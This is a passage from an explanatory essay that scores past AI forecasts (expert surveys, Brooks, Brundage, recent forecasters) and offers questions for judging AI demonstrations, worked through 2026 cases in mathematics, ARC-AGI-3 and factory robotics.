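The researchers' score of 0.21 is better than the 0.25 baseline. But a person who knew in advance that ten milestones would be met, and gave every milestone a 31 percent chance, would have scored the same. The researchers' score is partly a result of rounding, which makes them look more pessimistic than they were. Levermore also shuffled the forecasts among the milestones once and got 0.31. The average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27, so the researchers did have some idea of which milestones would come first.

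They also judged the overall pace fairly well. Levermore found that their score would have been 0.26 or 0.27 (he gives both figures) if they had expected every milestone to take 1.5 times as long, and 0.29 if they had expected every milestone 1.5 times sooner. AI had progressed faster than they expected in writing text and code, and more slowly in games and robotics. For example, they were 90 percent sure that a program would beat the best players of Angry Birds, a game about knocking down towers with a catapult, within six years. No program had done so, perhaps because no leading laboratory had seriously tried.

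Levermore warned that his decisions were partly subjective, that laboratories may have reached some milestones in secret, and that accurate short-term forecasts may be weak evidence of accuracy in long-term ones. He estimated that 7 to 15 milestones had been met.

Scott Alexander, who had bet against Gary Marcus on language models, disagreed with some of the decisions. Quick tests of ChatGPT persuaded him that it could translate as well as an untrained bilingual person, though his published list still marks that milestone as unmet. He at first wanted to reject the speech transcription milestone, but later accepted it because it requires only the skill of a typical person. Levermore had found no essay written entirely by ChatGPT that had received high marks, but Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, counted the history essay milestone as reached in 2023. Counting it as reached would raise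 the Brier score from 0.21 to 0.24.

Among the researchers who gave years, the median prediction for the essay was exactly the right year, which Alexander found "mind-boggling", but those who gave probabilities thought it unlikely even by 2026.

### AlphaStar

Levermore and Alexander also discussed StarCraft II, a computer game in which players command armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units, which they also have to build. DeepMind's program AlphaStar learned the game first from recordings of human players and then from playing other versions of itself. In December 2018 it beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, five games to none each. But it could view every visible part of the map at once, while a person has to move a camera around. When DeepMind announced the results in January 2019, Komincz won a game against a version that also had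 to move the camera.

By October 2019 a new version of AlphaStar, which also had limits on how fast it could act, placed above 99.8 percent of the game's ranked human players. The survey's milestone was harder because it required a program to beat the very best players at least half the time, using only a video of the screen. AlphaStar received data about the units directly from the game's software, and some people still played better. Levermore first counted the milestone as met but changed his mind after Alexander objected.

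### Scoring the ten-year forecasts

Nine of the milestones concern translation, telephone work, writing, music and well-known games. A strict grader would count a milestone as met only if someone had publicly done the task, or something at least as hard, by mid-2026.

By that standard, AI has met three of them. The translation milestone requires a system only to translate most kinds of text in widely used languages as well as a bilingual person with no skill as a translator. Systems passed that level before 2025, when the organisers of the annual translation contest had to look for harder texts. For essays, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 had earned the top grade on a college-level US history exam that includes essays. The Atari milestone requires a program to beat professional game testers on all Atari games. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the usual human scores on all 57 games in the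 standard test collection. Levermore and Alexander both marked this milestone as unmet, possibly because hundreds of other Atari games exist.

The evidence doesn't show that the other six milestones have been met. Google's and Meta's assistants make telephone calls, but there is little public evidence of how often they succeed, and answering a bank's customers is harder. In November 2025 an AI-generated country song topped a Billboard download chart, but that took only a few thousand sales and is much easier than reaching the Top 40. Showing that a song could pass for a particular artist's would take a blind test with experienced listeners, and song-generator companies have legal reasons not to run one. The best tests of AI fiction used passages of up to 450 words, not whole novels that might become bestsellers. AlphaStar did not meet the StarCraft milestone. The Go milestone allows about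 50,000 training games, about as many as Lee Sedol had probably played in his life, but AlphaGo Zero played nearly five million in its first three days of training.

| Milestone | Chance within ten years | Met by mid-2026? | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Translation | 50% | Yes | 0.250 |
| Telephone banking | 40% | No | 0.160 |
| History essay | 25% | Yes | 0.563 |
| Top 40 song | 27.5% | No | 0.076 |
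| Song in an artist's style | 60% | No | 0.360 |
| Bestselling novel or story | 1% | No | 0.000 |
| StarCraft II | 70% | No | 0.490 |
| All Atari games | 50% | Yes | 0.250 |
| Go with few training games | 10% | No | 0.010 |

The squared gaps add up to 2.16, so the Brier score is 2.16/9, or 0.24. Giving every milestone a 50% chance would have scored 0.25, so the researchers were barely better than a coin toss at predicting which milestones would be met. Their probabilities add up to 3.3 milestones, very close to the three that were met.

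The survey's definition of "feasible" allows a more generous count. By 2026, a leading laboratory that made a serious effort could probably have produced a good telephone banker, both kinds of song and a winning StarCraft program within a year. If these four count as met, the total rises to seven of nine, which means the researchers were far too cautious. Yet the Brier score rises only from 0.240 to 0.245, because the penalties for banking and the Top 40 go up while those for StarCraft and the artist's song go down. Judging these four milestones differently gives scores from 0.17 to 0.31. Counting the bestseller as met would change the score most, raising the strict score to 0.35, because the researchers had given it only a 1 percent chance.

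The other group of researchers, who gave years, were mostly more optimistic about these tasks. Drawing straight lines between their answers gives a 90 percent chance for each of telephone banking and StarCraft within ten years. Their forecasts score 0.33 under the strict decisions and 0.15 under the generous ones, so which group forecast better depends on how literally one takes the word "feasible".

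The score also depends on the choice of milestones. These nine leave out mathematics, where the researchers badly underestimated AI's progress. They gave a 5 percent chance that within ten years AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard contest for university students. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that a model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 contest, in which the best human scored 90. Adding this milestone raises the strict score from 0.24 to 0.31.

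### Asking again in 2022

In the summer of 2022 Grace repeated the survey with the same questions. About 740 researchers answered, only 45 of whom had taken part in 2016. Alexander reports that the 2022 group did much worse. Nine milestones came sooner than the group's median forecasts, and it had given eight of those less than a 10 percent chance of coming so early.

AI had already met some of these milestones when the researchers answered. The program Pluribus had beaten top poker professionals, including a World Series champion, in 2019, but the median forecast for playing well enough to win the World Series was 2027. According to Alexander, AI had also learned in 2021 to write simple sorting programs and to group pictures of unfamiliar objects, both of which the researchers expected in 2025.

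Researchers may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already done, and so read the question as asking for something harder. Alexander tested this explanation using five milestones that three judges considered met by ChatGPT, which came out about three months after the survey. These were not trick questions, yet the median forecasts ranged from four to ten years. But the judges may have been generous, since one milestone required better answers to factual questions than an expert with internet access could give, and the first version of ChatGPT had no internet access and often made things up. It is harder to find such an explanation for the poker result.

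Alexander suspects that researchers answer with a number that sounds reasonable, such as five or ten years for a moderately hard problem, whatever the year. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the median forecast date moved three years later. If researchers had been repeating the same number of years, it would have moved by six, so they had learned something from events, but not enough. This habit would have done little harm in 2016, when many moderately hard problems were five to ten years away, but by 2022 AI had solved some of them and was only months from solving others.

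### Brooks's list

Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who warned against confusing performance with competence, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and promised to review it every year until 2050. He gave years instead of probabilities, usually a year before which something would not happen and sometimes a year by which it would.

One entry was for a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context and does not easily fall into repeated patterns. Brooks expected a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2023 and deployed systems in 2025. In January 2024 he judged that ChatGPT had done half of this, since it avoided repeated patterns but had no lasting memory. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) concluded that he had been "too optimistic", but he now wanted an agent that talks as if it understands people's emotions and expectations, which was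 not part of the original prediction. OpenAI had begun letting ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations in April 2025, so Brooks was about right by the standard he set in 2018.

Brooks was more lenient about his prediction that by 2020 the popular press would start running stories that the era of deep learning was over. In January 2020 he thought the press had not quite reached that point. A year later he counted the prediction as correct, citing an *Economist* article about AI's limitations and people's disappointment with it, though disappointment with AI is not the same as the end of deep learning. In the same review he dismissed GPT-3 and wrote that its "random rants" would keep it out of any serious product. OpenAI released ChatGPT, built on a successor to GPT-3, less than two years later.

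Brooks also predicted that a widely accepted "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. In early 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024) reported that this had happened with large language models, and Brooks also claimed them as a success in his 2026 scorecard. But language models are a form of deep learning, and Brooks had complained in *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022) that all the candidates so far, including language models, derived from deep learning. He wrote that he would probably have to give himself a bad grade if nothing else came along.

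### Delivered, but not as promised

In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from the summer of 2026, Brooks uses the category "hemming and hawing" for things that seem to have arrived sooner than he predicted but differ from what their makers had promised. His main example is the driverless taxi. He had predicted that no such service would let passengers get in and out wherever they liked in a major American city before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, appears to offer one already, but its staff can send instructions to a car that can't handle a situation, and gig workers come out to shut doors that passengers have left open. Brooks therefore still claims that his prediction was accurate.

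Brooks has a point, because the companies had promised cars that would drive themselves. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars blocked junctions while they waited for a person to confirm that they could pass dark traffic lights. Brooks had raised the objection before Waymo's success, in his January 2021 review, where he urged reporters to ask driverless-car companies whether anyone could take control remotely. Reporters had asked the same question about Google's telephone assistant Duplex.

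But his 2018 prediction did not mention remote help, and a category like this can protect a forecaster from ever being wrong. Brooks also applies it unevenly. He had predicted that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028, and he now counts services like Waymo's when judging that entry. Because Waymo expected to be in about ten cities by the end of 2026, he marked the prediction correct 18 months early.

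In that review, Brooks settled seven predictions early. Six said that something would not happen before a certain year, and he marked them correct because it still had not happened. One of the six said that electric cars would not make up 30 percent of American car sales before 2027. Their share in 2025 was below 8.5 percent, and Brooks admits that even 2027 was probably "wildly optimistic". A prediction of this kind counts as correct even if the event comes decades later or never. The seventh said that commercial flights to the edge of space would take off more than once a week by 2026, which he conceded was too optimistic.

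### Miles Brundage grades himself

Miles Brundage, who had argued that AlphaGo owed much to its hardware, published forecasts for 2017 with probabilities. His *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018) reports that seven of the eleven forecasts he could judge came true, and gives a Brier score of 0.22. That score includes a twelfth forecast that he had said he would leave out. Without it, the score is 0.21.

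All four of his misses overestimated progress. For example, he had expected AI to essentially solve speech recognition that year, and he admitted relying too much on a few optimistic experts. But several of his forecasts set only a minimum, so they could not have been wrong by underestimating progress.

Brundage did best where he extended a trend. He gave an 80 percent chance that the best system's median score across several dozen Atari games would be between 300 and 500 percent of a professional tester's. It reached 434 percent. The trend held partly because that system used far more computing power than earlier ones. The best system with resources comparable to those of earlier systems reached only 223 percent.

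Another of his forecasts gave an AI system an even chance of beating a professional StarCraft player by the end of 2018. AlphaStar beat Wünsch and Komincz that December, but DeepMind did not announce the games until January. Someone who scored the forecast on New Year's Day would have got it wrong because, as Levermore warned, laboratories do not disclose everything at once.

### Forecasters in 2025 and 2026

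More recent forecasters have mostly predicted scores on standard tests. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, analysed predictions that 421 people made for the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
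| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

They predicted test scores fairly well, except in computer security, but expected only about half the actual revenue. Most of them thought powerful AI would arrive soon, so excessive caution about AI in general does not explain the low revenue forecast. Predicting a score one year ahead from recent results is much easier than predicting a new ability ten years ahead, so these results do not show that they were better forecasters than the researchers surveyed in 2016.

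Even forecasts for the next few months can be too low. In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts predicted the length of software task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that AI could complete with 80 percent success by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) puts their median answer at 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR reported a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model.

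| Claim | Three years later | December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Brundage, 2017: the best median Atari score will reach 300 to 500 percent of a tester's within the year | Right | Right |
| Brooks, 2018: conversational agents with long-term context will be in use in 2025 | Not yet due | Right |
| Brooks, 2018: by 2020 the popular press will run stories that deep learning is over | Right, on thin evidence | Right, on thin evidence |
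| Brooks, 2018: the next big thing beyond deep learning will emerge between 2023 and 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet due |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxi will let passengers choose any stop before 2032 | Not yet due | Wrong as worded |
| Brooks, 2021: GPT-3 will not be part of any serious product | Wrong | Wrong |

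## Reading a demonstration today

People who read about a new demonstration usually have only a news report to go on, and critics have written several guides to help them. Most of the questions in these guides would have helped readers judge the demonstrations of the 2010s. However, the questions mainly guard against believing too much, and many people in the 2010s were too skeptical.

### Three guides to AI claims

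In 2018 Microsoft announced that its software could answer questions about a document as well as a person could, and *Newsweek* wrote that millions of jobs were at risk. In *Six questions to ask yourself when reading about AI*, Marcus noted that every answer in Microsoft's test was stated explicitly in the text. If a passage said that Alexander pointed out a cat to Chloe and that she went to pet it, the software could not have answered whether Chloe saw the cat. Marcus then listed six questions, adapted from *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Ernest Davis.

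| Question from *Rebooting AI* | What it would have brought out in the 2010s |
| --- | --- |
| What did the system actually do? | IBM's cancer product passed on the preferences of a couple of dozen doctors |
| Can outsiders try their own examples? | Eugene Goostman could not add two marbles to two |
| If it beats humans, which humans? | Microsoft's translator was competing against weak human translations |
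| How robust is it? | A superhuman Go program lost to an opponent that amateurs could beat |
| How general is the result? | AlphaGo could play only Go |
| How far does it take us towards genuine AI? | Experts gave opposite answers about GPT-2 |

The first four questions are still useful because anyone with access to the program and its test results can answer them. The fifth is useful for judging a program but can mislead about the program's method, since AlphaGo's kind of training later helped produce general reasoning models. Nobody can answer the sixth by examining a demonstration, because it requires a forecast. Marcus answered in 2019 that AI was "further away than most people think". He gave no date, but within four years language models could answer questions like the one about Chloe's cat.

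Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) wrote *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* for reporters as well as readers. The two Princeton computer scientists had examined more than 50 articles from five outlets, according to their introductory post, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*. They found 19 problems in one *New York Times* feature about Bakpax, a program for marking schoolwork that shut down in 2022. The reporter had relied almost entirely on company spokespeople and wrote that the program taught itself to score, when it actually compared pupils' answers with correct ones that people had entered.

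Two of the pitfalls fit the 2010s especially well. One is playing down human labour, as in reports on Google's telephone assistant Duplex, and the other is giving performance figures without explaining them, as with Google's "60 percent" fewer translation errors. The list's warning about another pitfall, unjustified claims about future progress, has held up poorly. Kapoor and Narayanan's example is a 2021 prediction that clumsy chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational" and learn their users' habits. They objected that the article gave no evidence, which may be a fair criticism of the article. But GPT-3 could already hold conversations when they published the list on 30 September 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later. A reader who used the list to decide what to expect would have dismissed a prediction that largely came true.

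David Chapman, a former AI researcher, explains on his site Meaningness how a truthful demonstration can mislead. He imagines a 1950s television advertisement that shows a pile of dirty dishes and then cuts to clean ones. Viewers who had never seen a dishwasher might picture a robot with two arms at the sink and assume it could also make the bed. But a dishwasher is a box that sprays hot water, and people still have to pick up the greasy plates lying at odd angles, which is the hardest part for a robot.

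Chapman's advice to ask how a program works is good, but he still made poor forecasts. He suggested that neural translation might be an inefficient way of storing phrases in a lookup table. He also doubted that the machine learning of the time would lead to general-purpose household robots. Neural networks now translate whole documents well and control robots that can fold clothes.

### The cost of believing too little

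Much of the published advice is still to be wary of hype. In January 2026 the University of Michigan's STPP, a science-policy programme, told public service organisations to break through "the cloud of hype and sensationalism" around AI before weighing its benefits. That is sensible advice for an agency choosing a product, and it could have helped the cancer centre that spent $62 million on Watson, but it is less useful to an agency planning for the next five years. *Beyond the AI hype*, by the European think tank CFG, is more balanced. It accepts some of the sceptics' concerns but warns that others may underestimate current progress.

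Underestimating progress can also leave institutions unprepared. A university that believed in 2018 that open-ended conversation with machines was "nowhere in sight" had no reason to rethink how it set essays before ChatGPT arrived.

### A working list

These six questions guard against both mistakes:

1. How many attempts did the makers run, and who chose the ones on show?
2. What did people do behind the scenes?
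3. Can outsiders try the system, or at least check its output?
4. Does the method improve with more data and computing power? If it does, the next version may not make today's mistakes.
5. What was the trend before? In 2012 the ratings of Go programs were a better guide than the experts.
6. Is the claim about the system, about the method, a claim of principle or a dated forecast?

The first three questions are mostly about the system and the next two about the method. A video that Google released in December 2023 shows why a reader needs both kinds. In it, Google's new Gemini model appeared to talk aloud with a person about what was happening on camera, including the drawing of a duck. Google then told Bloomberg that it had given the model still images and typed prompts. People were right to distrust the video, but the staging didn't mean that the ability was far off. By the end of 2024,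 both Google and OpenAI offered assistants that could talk about live video.

### 722 mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It also disclosed how many problems it had tried. *OpenAI maths release* (Ana Maria Constantin, 2026) reported that the model had received about 4,000, so the 372 are roughly 9 percent of them. The average result took about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. The 9 percent includes partial progress, and it depends on how hard the chosen problems were.

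People seem to have done little of the work. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. One exception was a paper on the Riemann zeta function, which a person edited for readability. Two months earlier, people still worked with the model to write up its results, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

Outsiders cannot try the model. A week before the release, an advisory group of mathematicians had asked AI companies to stop testing private models on hard problems, and to publish the prompts, time and cost behind each result. But mathematicians can check a proof without access to the program that wrote it, which outsiders could not do with a recorded telephone call. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026), about 45 percent of the papers came with code that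 lets a computer check the proof. Those proofs are correct. OpenAI warned that some of the others might have problems.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts the day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The withdrawn share, 0.4 percent, is not a good estimate of the error rate, because mathematicians had only had a day to look and about 400 manuscripts had no computer-checkable version. The withdrawals also show that one mistake can invalidate several related papers.

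AI models improved quickly at mathematics before October. In July 2025 an OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The programmer Simon Willison quotes one of its makers, who credited general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing time per answer, not techniques specific to mathematics. In February 2026, according to its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI tried an internal model on ten research-level problems. In May another general-purpose model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry. Even Marcus, in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines*, called that result "clearly impressive", though he told readers to check the fine print.

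eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes the backlash in October 2025 after OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had made mathematical breakthroughs. GPT-5 had actually found solutions that mathematicians had already published. Critics were right about that announcement, but the mistake was a poor guide to what OpenAI's models would do seven months later.

A careful reader may conclude that the model can solve many open problems with very little human help, which is a claim about the system. The trend and the general-purpose training also support a claim about the method, that later models will probably solve more. It is harder to say how much the 372 results matter to mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* notes that results differ greatly in significance, and counting them gives each the same weight. The release also doesn't show that a model can choose problems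 worth solving, since OpenAI supplied them.

If experts found serious errors in most of the unchecked manuscripts, the reader should rely only on the computer-checked ones, which would still leave more than 300. If the released model did far worse on problems chosen by outsiders, that would be more damaging, because it would suggest that OpenAI's choice of problems, or help it had not mentioned, explained much of the success.

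### A perfect score on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games without instructions. Players have to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and people can solve all of the games. The best AI models scored under 1 percent when the test came out, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026). In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

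The two setups differ in what the model retains. ARC Prize describes them in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, its report on the previous version, which scored 99.9 and 62.7 percent in September. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long sessions, so it can build on earlier work.

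Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, used "harness" to mean the software that connects a model to a test. The headline overstates the harness's role. Nothing in ARC Prize's description suggests that the adapter knows anything about the games, so the model still had to work out the rules. But the opening paragraph of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gave only the 99.9 percent score, so readers who stopped there would not know that 37 points depended on the setup. The setup also affects which model appears to be ahead. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup, more than GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

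ARC Prize ran the September model at several levels of reasoning effort and published the scores, so readers can see how much choosing the best level raised the headline figure. With the adapter, the choice hardly mattered, because every level from medium to maximum scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent. On the standard setup, the score rose from 38.6 percent at medium effort to 62.7 percent at maximum. The extra computing per move also cut the total cost from about $48,000 to $26,000, because the model needed fewer moves.

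Outsiders can use GPT-6.2 Astra, which is available through ChatGPT and to software developers, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users have complained of failures despite the model's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders can also examine a rival system in full. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that Tufa Labs won a separate ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent, using a program that anyone can download and run offline.

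In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the September version impressive and probably a genuine advance. He thought the key question was how robust its new ability was, and noted that enthusiasts had received early access while sceptics had not. ARC Prize had found that the model wrote down the games' mechanics as logical rules in shorthand. Marcus took this as vindication of his long campaign for AI that uses symbols. But the model had developed the shorthand itself, so supporters of learning from data can also cite the result as evidence for their view.

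A careful reader may conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra can learn unfamiliar games of this kind about as well as people when it can keep its reasoning between moves. The September version already needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels. Scores on the standard setup rose from under 1 percent to 70.3 percent in eight months, which also supports a claim about the method. The score does not show that the model has general intelligence, because the games are short and have definite goals, unlike much of people's work. A sharp drop on a new set of games built on different principles would suggest that the skill is narrower than it looks. If the model also reached 100 percent on the standard setup, the argument about the adapter would no longer matter.

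### A humanoid robot on a car line

On 10 November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. A second model kept track of the overall job. In a trial with Mercedes-Benz, a humanoid robot called Apollo 2 picked loose metal brackets out of bins on working production lines and put them into containers in the order the line needed. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported a 96 percent success rate (*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Google had not chosen an easy task, since picking parts out of a loose pile is much like the work that Chapman's dishwasher leaves to people.

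The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng) reported that Google had not disclosed how many trials there were, how long the task took or how fast the line moved. If the robot succeeded in 24 of 25 trials, or 96 percent, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 80 to 99 percent. If it succeeded in 480 of 500, which is also 96 percent, the range would be 94 to 97 percent.

The meaning of a "success" matters just as much. Suppose a container needs ten brackets. If the robot places each one correctly with a probability of 0.96, and the errors are independent, the chance of a correct container is

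0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

so a third of the containers would have a mistake. If 96 percent refers to whole containers, the robot gets about 99.6 percent of brackets right. A reader would also want to know how often a person stepped in to free a stuck part or restart the robot, as people did for Duplex's calls and Waymo's taxis.

Outsiders cannot easily check how well Gemini Robotics 2.5 works. Abel (2026), in *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5*, reports that Google tested the model at plants in Hungary and Germany but that it is not yet available to the public. Google's robotics partners do have access, and if they publish their experience, it will be better evidence than the trial.

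Google's laboratory results say more about the method. It tested the model on over 200 tasks, and 凤凰网's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) lists three of them.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |

These are large gains, although the robot still fails to sweep up the rubbish about half the time. They also fit the recent trend. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a model Google had introduced in July that could control a humanoid's whole body. Dexterity still lagged at that point, according to *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids* (Constantin, 2026). The benefit of more data is less clear, because nobody has a collection of robot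 movements as large as the web's collection of text. InfoQ's *DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 Aims to Make Robots Safer, More Dexterous* (2026) lists faster learning among the new model's aims, which would reduce the data each task needs.

A careful reader may conclude that a humanoid robot can sort parts in a working car plant, at least during a trial, and that the method is improving quickly. The trial does not show that the robot is fast, reliable or cheap enough to do the job every day. If it handled one bracket a minute and failed on 4 percent of them, it would make about 19 mistakes in an eight-hour shift. Results for several thousand brackets, including the robot's speed and how often people helped, would resolve much of the uncertainty. A large order from Mercedes-Benz would also be good evidence. If the 96 percent success rate came from a few dozen slow attempts, the trial would show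 little about factory work, but the laboratory results would still be a reason to expect better robots.
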